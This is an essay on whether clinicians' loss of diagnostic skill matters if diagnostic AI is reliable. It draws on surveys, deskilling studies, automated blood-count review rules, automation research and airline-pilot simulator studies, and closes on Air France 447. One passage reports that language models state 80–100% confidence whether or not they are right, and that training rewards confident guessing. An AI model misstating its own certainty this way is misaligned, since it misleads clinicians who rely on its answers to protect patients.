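# Whether clinicians' loss of diagnostic skill matters if diagnostic AI is reliable enough

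## The question and the two main answers

Diagnostic AI is software that does part of the work of finding out what is wrong with a patient. It may outline a suspicious growth during a colonoscopy, read a mammogram or a photograph of the retina, or suggest diseases that would explain a set of symptoms. Doctors who hand this work over may lose the ability to do it themselves, and doctors disagree about how much that matters if the software does the job well. On the reallocation view, the loss is acceptable when the tool does the task well enough and human effort moves to better uses. The retained-expertise view holds that some clinicians must still be able to do the task themselves, because somebody has to check the tool, deal with the cases it handles badly and carry on when it breaks down.

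Speakers expressed both views at *Newsweek*'s AI Health Summit in New York, which Tanner covered in *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?* (2026). Eric Poon, chief health information officer at Duke Health, asked what would happen to bedside clinicians once AI could diagnose difficult cases more accurately and at lower cost. "When the AI is not there, everybody is uncomfortable," he said. Nabil Chehade, a surgeon and executive at the MetroHealth System, once had the same fear about younger surgeons who could not do open operations, but now thinks better technology has largely removed the need. Theo Zanos, head of health AI at Northwell Health, doubted that AI would replace doctors, and noted that radiologists are scarcer than ever a decade after the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton predicted their displacement. His point is about jobs, though, and a hospital that is short of radiologists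 can still employ some who read scans poorly without help.

Poon's unease is common. In Wolters Kluwer's *2026 Future Ready Healthcare Survey Report* (2026), 77% of US doctors, 70% of nurses and 68% of patients were concerned that overreliance on AI would lead to a loss of skills. The polling firm Ipsos surveyed 203 doctors, 152 nurses and 254 patients from online panels in March 2026. With samples of that size, the gap between doctors and nurses could be due to chance. Wolters Kluwer sells clinical reference software, so it has a commercial interest in doctors checking AI answers against a trusted source.

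In a larger survey, the American Medical Association's *Physician AI Sentiment Report* (2026), 88% of the 1,163 physicians who answered the question on skills were at least mildly concerned about skill loss. Seventy per cent were seriously concerned for current students and residents, 40% for their colleagues and 28% for themselves. Among doctors with less than ten years in practice, 35% were worried about their own skills, against 21% of those with more than thirty. In another survey of clinicians, which Diagnostic Imaging summarised, 39% were concerned about overreliance and skill loss, so wording and sample clearly affect the results a good deal.

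Doctors have kept adopting AI despite this worry. The share who use it several times a day at work rose from 10% to 38% in a year, according to Wolters Kluwer. Vaidya (2026) reported in November, in *Despite concerns, AI becomes daily fixture in physician workflows*, that many physicians now use it when making clinical decisions.

### Losing a skill and never having it

Fear of losing skill is weak evidence that skill is being lost, and there is less research on the subject than the surveys might suggest. In *AI-induced Deskilling in Medicine*, Natali, Marconi and colleagues (2025) searched three databases and the citations of the articles they found. They identified 22 articles that dealt seriously with the subject: interview studies, reviews, conceptual essays and opinion pieces. They concluded that firm evidence remains limited.

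Deskilling is the loss, through disuse, of a skill that a person once had. Never-skilling, which Natali and colleagues call "upskilling inhibition", is the failure to acquire a skill because a tool did the work during training. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support*, a paper on how clinicians and AI interact, credits Berzin and Topol's *Preserving clinical skills in the age of AI assistance* (2025) with grouping these two risks with a third, mis-skilling, in which a clinician learns the AI's mistakes as if they were correct. The physicians in the American survey worried mainly about students and residents, so they mostly fear never-skilling.

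*Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) describes two studies from outside medicine that show the difference. Tapani Rinta-Kahila and colleagues studied accountants who had relied on an automated system for more than a decade. When the system went away, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks, which is deskilling. Researchers at the AI company Anthropic gave 52 software engineers a basic coding task and prompted half of them to use an AI assistant. On a quiz afterwards, the assisted group averaged 50% and the others 67%, and the assisted group did especially badly on questions about finding errors in code. One short exercise cannot establish that anyone will never learn, but people need to be able to find errors to supervise a machine.

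Any test of skill loss has to separate assisted performance (how well the clinician and AI do together) from unassisted performance (how well the clinician does without it), because one can rise while the other falls. A Polish study of colonoscopy, the best-known medical evidence of deskilling, measured a fall in unassisted performance.

### The reallocation view

Robert Wachter, who chairs the department of medicine at the University of California, San Francisco, can no longer read a map and does not mind. In AAMC's *Could using AI erode a doctor’s ability to think?*, an article from the Association of American Medical Colleges, Wachter calls the present state of health care "immoral" in its quality and cost, so that holding AI back is itself a harmful choice. The physician's newsletter samirgrovermd goes further and accepts never-skilling in some areas, on the ground that manual work is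 inefficient wherever a safe automated method exists. *From de‐skilling to up‐skilling* adds that AI can take over repetitive work such as documentation and billing. In its strongest form the argument runs:

1. Patients benefit from a correct and timely diagnosis, whoever or whatever makes it.
2. On the task in question, the AI, or a clinician working with it, makes fewer harmful errors than a clinician alone.
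3. This advantage lasts after clinicians have lost the skill.
4. When the AI is absent or wrong, the extra harm that comes from the lost skill is smaller than the gain on all the other days.
5. The time that clinicians would have spent on keeping the skill goes to work that does patients more good.

It follows that losing the skill is acceptable, and that refusing the tool in order to keep the skill costs patients something.

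The argument can hold even if deskilling does some harm, provided the AI is available often enough. Suppose clinicians diagnose a share U of cases correctly before the AI arrives, a share A with its help, and a share D without it once their skill has faded. If the AI is unavailable for a fraction q of cases, the overall share of correct diagnoses is (1 − q)A + qD, which is higher than U as long as q is below (A − U)/(A − D). With U at 80%, A at 90% and D at 70%, the AI could be unavailable for up to half of cases before patients were worse off on average. For clinicians who never learned the task and get only 30% right alone, the limit drops to one case in six. Ordinary computer downtime is far below either limit.

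So a modest loss of unassisted skill is a weak objection by itself. But the calculation treats A as fixed, although a clinician who has lost the skill may also get worse at correcting the AI. It also assumes that the AI is unavailable at random, when it may fail on the hardest patients or across a whole region at once, and it counts every wrong diagnosis equally. In a Wolters Kluwer survey, 61% of clinicians said that AI was freeing up time for patient care and 23% said that it was not, but these are impressions, not measurements of time saved.

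### The retained-expertise view

Monteith, Glenn and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and deskilling in medicine*, give most of the opposing case. Clinicians verify an AI's output partly from their own knowledge, untrained staff may not recognise exceptions, and a breakdown does more damage where people have fewer skills to fall back on. They also warn of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output despite evidence against it. *Deskilling dilemma* adds a concern about adaptive expertise, the ability to carry knowledge into unfamiliar and ambiguous situations. Clinicians who lack it may do very well in familiar, well-supported situations and struggle outside them. The argument can be put like this:

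1. Diagnostic AI will go on making some errors that harm patients unless a person catches them.
2. Catching such an error takes much the same knowledge as doing the task.
3. Some patients have rare or unusual conditions that the AI handles badly, and a clinician has to work these out.
4. The AI will sometimes be unavailable, and patients will still need a diagnosis.
5. Clinicians keep the necessary abilities, and trainees acquire them, only by regular practice on real cases, ordinary ones included.

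Clinicians should therefore go on doing enough of the task unaided, even where the AI is better on average.

Catching the AI's errors, handling rare cases and working when the AI breaks down are separate reasons for clinicians to keep their diagnostic skill. If practice is the only way to keep it, any one of these reasons is enough to justify continued practice. Monteith and colleagues draw on existing work and present no new data, so each premise still needs to be tested in particular kinds of diagnosis.

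The claim about error-catching matters most to this dispute. In *The Age of De-Skilling* (2025), an essay in *The Atlantic*, the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah describes an experiment in which people and machines sorted pictures of similar birds and tried to spot fake hotel reviews. People were better than the machine at sorting the birds, and the two together did better than either alone. The machine was better at spotting fake reviews, but people overruled it too often and made the combined result worse. The bird result supports the retained-expertise view that a skilled human partner improves the outcome. The review result is less favorable to that view, because it suggests that a human check may do harm where the machine is clearly the better judge, and that the remedy could be to remove the check.

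*Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* points out that expertise is uneven, and that a doctor with long general experience may have only a weak mental picture of a particular rare condition. Reading a thousand ordinary scans without AI for practice will not supply that picture unless general skill carries over, as the idea of adaptive expertise assumes. Simulated cases might work better, and Wachter suggests AI tools that periodically test or coach their users. Even skills that doctors keep may become outdated. Germenis (2026), in *Ontological deskilling*, argues that precision medicine keeps regrouping patients by molecular markers and predicted risk, so expertise built on older disease categories may no longer match the patients a doctor sees.

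### What "reliable" can mean

Supporters of reallocation usually add that the AI must be reliable enough, which requires four properties. The most familiar is accuracy on ordinary cases, which make up most of a test set and most of a clinic's day. The second is accuracy on rare cases, which has to be measured separately because errors on them barely affect a system's overall accuracy. If a disease affects one patient in a thousand, a system that misses every case loses only a tenth of a percentage point. The third is availability when clinicians need the system, despite network failures, software updates and mismatched equipment. The fourth is that failures are noticeable, so that someone can act before the patient is harmed.

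OpenEvidence, an AI application that answers doctors' questions from medical journals, shows how much test scores can differ from reliability in use. Its maker announced in 2025 that it had scored 100% on the US medical licensing examination. AAMC reports that in a pilot study from December of that year, it answered only about a third of questions on complex and subspecialty cases correctly. Newer versions may well do better, and exam questions are only a stand-in for ordinary patients. But the perfect score did not reveal this weakness, and it could not show whether the application would load during a network failure. A user might also miss a wrong answer, because it can have the same fluent summary and references as a right one.

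The four properties are relevant to different premises. Poor availability requires a reserve of clinicians who can work without the AI, but people can at least tell when there is an outage. Unnoticed errors are harder to plan for because a backup helps only after someone suspects a problem. In the Wolters Kluwer survey, 73% of clinicians were somewhat or very confident that they could tell without consulting an outside source whether an AI answer was clinically valid, but the survey did not test this ability.

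### Benign, erosive and constitutive loss

Appiah distinguishes types of deskilling by what else is lost with the skill. Most deskilling is benign in the long view. Telegraphers' fluency in dots and dashes disappeared with the telegraph, and few people miss long division on paper. In erosive deskilling, overreliance weakens basic mental or perceptual abilities with no compensating gain. It depletes reserve skills, which people seldom need but must have when the usual system fails. Constitutive deskilling is the loss of capacities that make people human, which for Appiah include judgment, imagination and empathy.

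Benign and erosive loss are harder to separate in medicine than the definitions imply, because a tool may improve diagnosis on most days while also weakening doctors' reserve skills. Appiah sides with the doctor who uses AI in colonoscopy, because patients do better overall even if individual doctors become slightly less skilled. On this account, not every doctor needs reserve skills as long as they exist somewhere in the system. The US Naval Academy, for example, went back to teaching navigation by the stars because it feared GPS jamming, and a few competent navigators may be enough for a fleet.

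A hospital network could likewise have a few specialists keep up their diagnostic skills. That would help in an outage if patients can wait or travel. It would do much less about unnoticed errors, because clinicians would call a specialist only when they had a reason to doubt the AI's answer.

No amount of reliability can answer the objection from constitutive loss. If a system were accurate on common and rare cases alike, never went down and flagged its own mistakes, the arguments from oversight, rare cases and failure would lose their force, but a doctor could still complain that something worth having had gone. Appiah recalls the pulp-mill workers whom the social psychologist Shoshana Zuboff studied in the 1980s. They had judged pulp by touch until computers took over the controls. The new system was faster, cleaner and safer, but it took the meaning out of the work.

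The reply is that medicine exists for patients, and they bear the harm if a doctor misses cancers in order to preserve a skill. This seems decisive for a narrow perceptual task such as spotting a polyp. It is weaker for judgment and empathy, because patients come to doctors partly for those. For example, even when a scan has been read correctly, someone still has to decide with a frail patient of ninety whether a small, slow-growing tumour is worth treating.

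## Pocket calculators and automated blood counts

Supporters of the reallocation view often point out that people have handed skills over to machines before with little harm. Their usual examples are pocket calculators and the laboratory machines that count blood cells. Both machines did make life easier and did little harm, but people kept more of the old skills than the comparison suggests.

### Calculators and maps

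In *No, AI won't deskill students*, the academic blogger carlolc argues that nobody lost anything useful when calculators removed the need for long division by hand and the ability faded. The blogger applies the same reasoning to AI in general. People can let a skill go if AI does the task well, but they still need it if AI does the task badly, and teachers who mark down bad work will make them learn it. carlolc makes exceptions for things that children learn best early and for emergencies, when there is no time to start learning and a few surgeons and pilots should therefore have kept the old abilities.

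Robert Wachter says "that's fine" about no longer being able to read a map, but he does not view diagnosis the same way, at least for now. He told AAMC that doctors need to stay sharp because AI tools are not always available, and pointed to the simulator tests that airline pilots take every six months.

Even in the map example, drivers may be losing more than the ability to read a map. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) cites research by Dahmani and Bohbot in which habitual users of satellite navigation had worse spatial memory, and lost more of it over three years, than people who used it less. This correlation does not prove that satellite navigation caused the decline, but if it did, this broader loss would be closer to what Appiah means by erosive loss.

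There is far more research on calculators, nearly all of it on schoolchildren. In 1986 Hembree and Dessart combined 79 studies of calculator use in school mathematics. Pupils who used calculators alongside ordinary lessons did better on paper-and-pencil tests than pupils who did not, in every grade except the fourth (ages nine to ten). In that grade, sustained use seemed to hold average pupils back. Scores were much higher when the tests allowed calculators.

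Ellington repeated the analysis in 2003 with 54 studies. Pupils' calculation and problem-solving improved when they used calculators in both lessons and tests. When the tests did not allow calculators, the results were mixed, but overall the pupils who had used them in lessons were no worse at working without them.

Hodgen, Foster and colleagues (2018) reached similar conclusions in a newer British review of research on pupils aged 9 to 14, *Improving Mathematics in Key Stages Two and Three*. According to the Research School Network's summary, *From soundbite to sound practice*, using calculators can make children better at arithmetic without one if teachers combine them with mental and written methods. Such pupils also tend to use calculators less often. Hodgen and colleagues advise against daily use in primary school and favour freer access in secondary school.

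These results are reassuring about never-skilling. But the children's teachers kept teaching them arithmetic, so the studies cannot show what happens when people stop practising. They are better evidence that people can still learn while using a tool than that they no longer need to learn. In medicine, they would support giving trainees AI along with plenty of unaided work, and perhaps withholding AI in the earliest stage.

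The better argument for reallocation is that many adults have forgotten long division and get by perfectly well. They can because a working calculator gives the right answer to whatever they type. Most of the remaining errors come from typing the wrong thing, and a rough estimate catches many of those. Someone who could not divide 4,183 by 47 on paper can still see that the answer should be near 90 and that 890 must be wrong. In the Los Angeles Times' 1987 report *Educators Adding Up Benefits of Calculators*, some teachers credited calculators with reviving the neglected practice of estimation. The Education Endowment Foundation's *EEF publishes new review of evidence on Maths teaching* likewise suggests teaching pupils to estimate the answer to a difficult sum before using a calculator.

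Arithmetic is an exception to the retained-expertise view, because people can catch errors by estimating, even if they can't do the whole calculation. It is much less clear that diagnosis has an equivalent. A doctor may notice that a suggested disease makes no sense in a child, or that a drug dose is ten times too high. But no rough check will reveal that a small tumour is missing from a scan report, and finding it requires looking at the scan properly.

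carlolc replies that judging work and producing it are separate skills. A good editor may be unable to write a novel, and students can learn to judge proofs without writing any, provided somebody corrects them when they judge badly. That is plausible, but the correction has to come from someone or something that knows the right answer. The argument also treats AI as either good or bad at a task, when a system may be excellent on most patients and poor on a few who look much like the rest.

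Margondai and colleagues give another reason why the calculator may be a poor precedent for AI. Earlier tools took over storage and calculation, while generative AI can take over reasoning and writing. They treat this as a hypothesis with only weak support so far. They also cite a meta-analysis of 57 studies, covering more than 400,000 older adults, in which people who used everyday technology had a lower risk of cognitive impairment. Healthier people may simply use more technology, but the result does not support a general fear that machines make people less intelligent.

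### How a machine counts blood

A full blood count is one of the most common tests in medicine. It measures the red cells that carry oxygen, the white cells that fight infection and the platelets that help blood to clot. Another part of the test, the differential, sorts the white cells into types. Wallace Coulter patented the principle behind the first automatic counters in 1953, according to *Automated Detection of Dysplasia*. But *Highly Sensitive and Linear Resonator-Based Biosensor for White Blood Cell Counting* reports that, until the early 1970s, the only universally accepted way to count white cells was for a trained person to look at a stained smear of blood.

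Much automated blood counting still uses Coulter's method. The analyser dilutes the blood and draws it through a tiny hole with an electric current running across it. Each cell briefly changes the electrical resistance, producing a pulse. The analyser counts cells by counting the pulses, and it uses the size of each pulse to measure the cell and tell small platelets from larger red cells, as described in the methods section of *Magnitude and Predictors of Leukopenia and Thrombocytopenia in Adults With HIV/AIDS*.

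Sorting the white cells takes more chemistry. *Automated Hematology Analyzers in Diagnosis of Plasmodium vivax Malaria* describes analysers in which a reagent dissolves the red cells and makes the white cells' membranes leaky. A fluorescent dye then enters the white cells and stains their DNA and RNA. As the cells pass through a laser beam, light scattered forwards indicates their size and light scattered sideways indicates how grainy they are inside. The analyser plots each cell as a dot, and the common types form separate clusters.

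If a cloud of dots appears in an area that should be nearly empty, or two clusters run together, the analyser attaches a warning, called a flag, to the result. The most serious flag is for blasts, immature white cells that normally stay in the bone marrow but spill into the blood in acute leukaemia.

In the Sysmex XN series, a widely used family of analysers, a suspicious sample can go through a second channel, which uses a different reaction and is designed to separate leukaemic cells from cells merely responding to an infection. Romano, Becherucci and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic Performance of Leukocyte Abnormality Detection in a Large Cohort*, followed this process in about 8,000 healthy Italian blood donors. The first channel flagged 23 of them, or roughly three in a thousand. The researchers examined all 23 samples by smear and by flow cytometry, which identifies cells by the proteins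 on their surface. Both methods found abnormalities in 12 samples. Most of these showed only an immune reaction, but one donor had a small abnormal population of B cells that would otherwise have gone unnoticed.

The second channel cut false alarms but also cleared a few samples whose smears showed unusual cells. Romano and colleagues therefore concluded that somebody still has to look at the cells. They did not examine the donors whom the analyser had passed as normal, so their figures are useful for assessing false alarms but of very little use for assessing missed disease.

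### The rules for calling in a person

A laboratory needs rules for when a person should look at a smear. MercyOne's *CBC Diagnostic Flowchart* (2025) is a current example from a US hospital group. A normal result goes straight into the patient's record. A technologist looks at the smear if more than 20% of the white cells are monocytes, if there are any blasts, or if the analyser cannot produce a reliable differential.

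Many laboratories' rules for checking automated blood counts go back to a meeting of 20 experts in 2002. They drew up 83 rules, tested them on 13,298 blood samples in 15 laboratories and then reduced them to 41, as *The international consensus group for hematology review* (2005) reports. The group's founder, Berend Houwen, wanted a common standard because the criteria for what needed checking varied from one laboratory to another.

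The test was unusually thorough because staff reviewed a smear from every sample, including those the rules would have let through, so the group could tell what the rules missed. The International Society for Laboratory Hematology's *Consensus Guidelines* give the totals, which work out as follows for every 1,000 samples.

| | Smear abnormal | Smear normal |
|---|---|---|
| Sent for review | 112 | 186 |
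| Released without review | 29 | 673 |

The rules sent 29.8% of samples for review, and most of those turned out to be normal. They also missed 386 of the 1,869 abnormal smears, or about 21%, which would have gone out without anyone looking at them. The missed smears made up 2.9% of all samples.

Missing a fifth of abnormal samples is a lot for a system that people hold up as a model of safe automation. But the group counted many mild findings as abnormal, such as a moderate number of giant platelets or more than five atypical lymphocytes, and the totals do not separate these from leukaemia. Many of the missed samples would still have had accurate cell counts, and a doctor would have seen those counts. Beckman Coulter, which sells analysers and so had an interest in the outcome, paid for the meeting through an unrestricted grant, and two of the group's listed participants worked for the company.

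The group was right to tell laboratories to test the rules on their own patients before using them. Froom, in *Manual peripheral blood smear review*, found that adding the consensus criteria would send 13.9% of outpatient samples for review, compared with 7.2% under the laboratory's own criteria. The figure fell to 2.6% once staff could compare a result with the same patient's earlier ones. *Use of middleware data to dissect and optimize hematology autoverification* found that several laboratories released between 76% and 85% of blood counts automatically.

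The rules may also miss a disease they were not mainly designed to find. Vaughan, Alli and colleagues (2018), in *Assessment of International Consensus Group for Haematology smear review rules*, applied them to 153 samples from Johannesburg that contained malaria parasites. The rules called for a review of 132, including every case of severe malaria, and missed 21. Two-thirds of the missed samples had fairly normal haemoglobin levels and platelet counts, which gave little reason for suspicion. A doctor who knew the patient had just come back from a malarial area could still have asked for a smear.

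### A sample with leukaemic cells

A woman of forty might see her doctor about bruises and tiredness before anyone suspects that she has acute leukaemia. By the time her blood reaches the laboratory, staff will already have run that day's control samples through the analyser. *Analytical agreement and clinical interchangeability of routine complete blood count parameters* describes a laboratory where staff run controls at three known levels every day and test patients' blood only if the results fall within set limits. They also recheck the calibration when they start a new batch of reagent.

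The analyser counts 60 billion white cells per litre, several times the normal number, and 40 billion platelets, far too few. It also raises a blast flag. Under the consensus rules, any one of these findings in a new patient calls for a smear. If the flag failed, either count alone would still send the sample to a technologist.

The technologist spreads a drop of her blood on a glass slide, stains it and counts perhaps a hundred white cells by type. This step matters because the analyser can only flag that blasts may be present, not count them. Once the technologist has seen blasts, the slide goes to a pathologist. Beaumont Laboratory's *Smears Left for Pathologist Review and Cases Requiring STAT Review* (2019) sets out a procedure for prompt pathologist review of newly discovered blasts. The woman's doctor can then arrange bone marrow tests and treatment.

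Ramiah, Pillay and Rapiti (2023), in *Performance of the automated Sysmex XN-3000 analyser*, tested the blast flag at a referral hospital in Durban by comparing the analyser with microscopy on 250 samples, over half of them from patients with blood disorders or cancer. The flag had a sensitivity of 96.3% and a specificity of 84.9%, but so few samples contained blasts that the true sensitivity could be from about 81% to nearly 100%. Fewer than half of the flagged samples contained blasts, which is tolerable when the next step is a few minutes at a microscope.

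The analyser also made serious errors in three samples. It reported an excess of monocytes, a normal type of white cell, when the microscope showed that more than 20% of the white cells were blasts, about the level at which doctors usually diagnose acute leukaemia. The blast flag missed only one sample in the whole study, so at least two of these three should also have carried that warning.

The one sample the flag missed came from a cancer patient on chemotherapy who had hardly any white cells left, 21% of them blasts. The analyser seems to be generally weak on samples like this. Ramiah and colleagues cite a Korean study in which its second channel detected blasts in only 56% of samples with very low white-cell counts. These samples contain few cells to detect, and chemotherapy may change how the cells take up the dye.

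Under the consensus rules, a low white-cell count in a new patient is itself a reason to make a smear, so the missed sample could still have reached a microscope. A repeat sample taken within three days is riskier, because a low count then triggers a review only if it has changed by more than the laboratory's limit. The updated international recommendations from 2026 include tightening or dropping several of the cut-offs for white cells and platelets, because they create a lot of work and rarely lead to a finding. A hospital that treats leukaemia would have good reason to keep the cut-off for low white-cell counts.

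Even when the analyser is reliable, staff are also not always there to act on its flags. In the hospital studied in *Leukoerythroblastosis was associated with 90-day mortality in adult ICU patients with sepsis*, the analysers ran day and night, but staff mostly evaluated flags and read smears during the day on weekdays. A sample taken on a Saturday night would generally be counted by the machine but not reviewed by a person.

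### Whether technologists have lost their skill

If automation erodes skill, half a century of automated blood counts should have made technologists at least slightly worse at microscope work. No study seems to have tested this directly. A good one would give the same slides to technologists in different decades, or compare laboratories that automated early with laboratories that automated late.

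Brown, Simonds and Mosse (2026), in *Improving laboratory criteria to reduce unnecessary peripheral blood smear reviews by pathologists*, come nearest to measuring how well technologists read smears today. They examined 1,782 cases at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in which a technologist had read a smear and passed it to a pathologist. The pathologist changed or added to the reading in 11% of cases, and in 6% of cases the change was likely to affect the patient's care. The proportions were about the same when the smear was sent for review because of blasts.

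When technologists passed on a slide because they were unsure what the cells were, pathologists changed the reading 77% of the time. That is a good sign, because it means the technologists tended to know when they needed help. But Brown and colleagues had no earlier figures to compare with, and they could not count abnormal cells that technologists had missed and never passed on. Their results therefore don't show whether skill had declined, improved or stayed the same.

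The Vanderbilt figures also show how much practice technologists still get. The 1,782 cases were about 3.9% of the smears that technologists read because of a flag and about 0.18% of all blood counts, which implies roughly 46,000 smears and a million counts in a year and a half. Technologists looked at fewer than one sample in twenty but still read thousands of smears a month, and disease was far more common in these than in the samples the machine had passed. Because of false alarms, they also saw plenty of normal blood.

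So laboratories stopped using the skill on ordinary samples but kept it in regular use for difficult ones. Some of that remaining work was still unnecessary. Vanderbilt's pathologists did 310 reviews because of an abnormal platelet count, none of which changed anything, and the laboratory has since stopped sending them slides for that reason. The American Society for Clinical Pathology's *Effective Test Utilization Recommendations* go further and treat a doctor's routine request for a pathologist to look at a smear as obsolete. Reallocation is working as it should here, because scarce experts spend less time confirming what a machine and a technologist have already got right.

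There is more evidence of a shortage of skilled people than of a decline in their skill. Ramiah and colleagues say that tight budgets have reduced the number of experienced smear readers worldwide, and a speaker at an industry discussion in CAP Today complained that experts were retiring faster than laboratories could replace them. Companies that sell automation, which benefit from such a shortage, took part in that discussion. A laboratory can lose expertise when experts retire even if no individual's skill declines, because successors who have seen fewer smears may never reach the same level.

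Software is now starting to do some of the microscope work as well. Romano and colleagues used a system that photographs the cells on a slide and displays the images for review, and they report that such systems can cut manual slide review by around 40%. According to *Real-World Application of Digital Morphology Analyzers*, microscopy remains the gold standard but is slow and depends on experienced staff, who do not always agree. Automating it could therefore make results more consistent, but it would also take away some of the practice that has maintained the skill until now.

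### What made it safe to rely on these machines

Calculators and blood analysers have little in common as machines. People could rely on them for much the same reasons, though, and blood counts show these most clearly:

1. The task stays the same from year to year.
2. Users know how often the machine is wrong, including on the cases that it passes as normal.
3. The machine flags most of the cases that it cannot handle, and somebody acts on the flags.
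4. Staff regularly test the machine on samples with known answers.
5. An independent method can show what the right answer was.

A calculator meets these conditions so easily that nobody thinks about them. Blood analysers meet them only because laboratories work hard to ensure that they do. Diagnostic AI varies a good deal in how well it meets them, and a program that reads one kind of image comes much closer than a language model that takes questions about any symptom.

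An image-reading program with fixed software has a fairly stable task, but a new scanner or a different mix of patients can change how well it performs, much as a new batch of reagent can affect a blood analyser. Language models are less stable, because doctors ask them widely varied questions in different ways and developers replace the models every few months. A hospital may therefore be using a different model from the one it tested a few months earlier.

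Good estimates of error rates exist for some image-reading systems, and later trials have improved them. Test scores for language models are a less trustworthy guide to ordinary use. Margondai and colleagues list several reasons, including test questions that leak into the training data and companies that grade their own products. Finding any system's misses requires skilled people to examine cases it has cleared, as the consensus group did. A hospital could do this continuously for a random sample of patients, as cervical-screening laboratories do with slides they have already passed as normal. It would then need clinicians who can read such cases without AI.

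Language models do worst at flagging their own failures. Margondai and colleagues cite research in which models' stated confidence was between 80% and 100% whether or not their answers were right, and they note that common training methods reward a confident guess over an answer of "I don't know". The confidence figures come from models released by 2023, and newer ones may do better. A blood analyser, by contrast, flags results at fixed thresholds that a laboratory can check for itself.

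Image-reading programs are in a better position, because a clinic can send every case with a borderline score to a clinician. Autonomous eye-screening systems already reject photographs too poor to grade. A clear picture of a disease missing from the training data is harder for a program to recognise, and the program may confidently label it as something else, as the analyser in Durban did when it reported blasts as monocytes.

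A hospital could easily introduce regular control samples by running a fixed set of old scans through its AI every morning and comparing the answers with the known diagnoses. This would show whether a software update had changed the AI's answers, but it would test less than control blood does. Control blood passes through the same tubes, reagents and lasers as a patient's sample, whereas a stored scan doesn't test the camera or the person holding it. A language model's control cases would also have to stay private, or they could end up in the next version's training data.

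Only some diseases have a test that can check the AI's diagnosis independently. A biopsy can show whether a growth is cancer without relying on anyone's reading of the scan, and flow cytometry can identify blood cells without anyone reading a smear. If such tests become cheap enough to use widely, laboratories may need few people who can read smears. But doctors usually order a biopsy only after someone has seen something suspicious, so biopsies are a poor way to find what everyone missed. Many everyday diagnoses, such as migraine, have no such test. The only check on the AI is then the judgement of another clinician, who needs to have kept making that diagnosis without AI.

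## Airline pilots and cervical-screening laboratories

Technologists still read thousands of blood smears a month because the analysers send them the difficult samples. Many other machines leave people with far less to do, so an employer who wants to keep the old skill has to arrange for people to practise it. Airlines do this by drilling every pilot. England's cervical-screening programme instead closed most of its laboratories and gave the remaining slides to a smaller group of people, who read them all year round.

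### The hardest moments and the least practice

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automation can make the human part of a job harder. She wrote mainly about industrial plants, where designers automated whatever they could and left the rest to operators, who had to watch the machine and take over when it failed. Expert operators gradually lost their skills without practice. But they usually took over because something had gone wrong, and they then needed more skill than on an ordinary day. They also needed to know what the plant had been doing. Operators who ran plants by hand would arrive up to half an hour early for their shift to get a feel for this.

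Watching the machine is no easier. People cannot pay attention for more than about half an hour to a display on which almost nothing happens, so the system needs an alarm, and somebody then has to notice when the alarm fails. If the company installed the computer because it makes better decisions than people do, the operator has what Bainbridge called "an impossible task", with no good way to tell which of the computer's decisions to reject.

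The point about attention applies only partly to medicine, because checking an AI's reading of one scan after another is different from watching a dial all night. The argument about taking over applies much more directly, and so does Bainbridge's remark about the next generation. She noted that former manual operators were supervising the automated plants of the day, and that their successors could not be expected to have the same skills. People began to worry about the same problem, called never-skilling, in medical students only four decades later.

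Bainbridge suggested letting operators run the plant by hand for a short time in each shift, or giving them simulator practice if that was impractical. Simulators can't reproduce faults that nobody has foreseen, so training for extreme situations should teach general strategies rather than set responses. The most successful automated systems might need the most spending on training, because their operators get the least practice at work. This is a problem for the reallocation view, which assumes that the time saved can go to other work.

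### What airline pilots forget

*The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) tested these ideas on 16 working airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots had flown almost 18,000 hours on average. Their co-pilot worked for the researchers and followed orders but gave no advice.

The pilots could still fly by hand. During arrival they missed more speed and altitude targets without the autopilot than with it, but the difference was not statistically significant. Yet only two of the 16 ever practised with both the autopilot and the flight director switched off. The flight director is a display that shows the pilot how to steer.

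The pilots were much worse at navigating. When the researchers took away the computer that normally follows the route, only one pilot completed the arrival, the approach and an aborted landing without a significant error. Four never set the final approach course printed on their chart, and three descended below the lowest permitted altitude. The pilots had trouble keeping track of where they were and what had to happen next, though nearly all of them still knew how to tune the radio beacons.

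The researchers also made instruments fail after secretly disabling the system that would have warned the pilots. When the airspeed readings became false, every pilot said something was wrong, but 15 of the 16 followed the readings until the stall warning went off. An aircraft stalls when air meets the wings at too steep an angle and they lose lift. Fourteen pilots lowered the nose, which is the right first response, but only five added thrust. Half the pilots set off the warning at least four times.

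So people may notice a failure and still handle it badly. This matters for diagnosis because a doctor who suspects that the AI is wrong must then work out what is right. An older experiment by Mengelkoch and colleagues, which Casner and colleagues set out to follow up, also found that pilots who had not flown for four months could still handle the controls. But they had become considerably worse at remembering procedures and recognising abnormal situations. Most diagnosis depends more on these mental skills than on manual ones.

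The simulator study has clear limits. Casner and colleagues did not test the pilots before they became used to automation, and relied only on the pilots' own reports that they had once practised these skills a good deal. Real co-pilots would also have caught some of the errors.

The study's most worrying result is that the seven pilots who said they at least sometimes practised dealing with puzzling instrument readings in their airline's regular training did no better than the others. The researchers suspected that this training covered only a few familiar failures. A hospital that tested its doctors on the same ten scans every year would probably be no better at maintaining their diagnostic skill.

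Pilots whose minds wandered more during the session set off more stall warnings (a strong correlation, 0.76). Casner and colleagues think that following the automation closely may preserve thinking skills, although less able pilots may just be more prone to distraction. The medical equivalent would be for doctors to reach their own diagnosis before looking at the AI's. This takes time and does not always help. Bainbridge cites an experiment in which a computer aid made performance worse because operators still made every decision themselves and then had to check the computer as well.

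### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, ice crystals blocked the airspeed sensors of an Air France Airbus flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, and the autopilot disconnected. The captain had just gone to rest, so two co-pilots had to fly by hand at 35,000 feet. One of them pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed, lost speed and stalled. The airspeed readings were valid again within about a minute, but the crew never recognised the stall, even though the stall warning had sounded continuously for most of a minute. The aircraft hit the Atlantic less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people on board.

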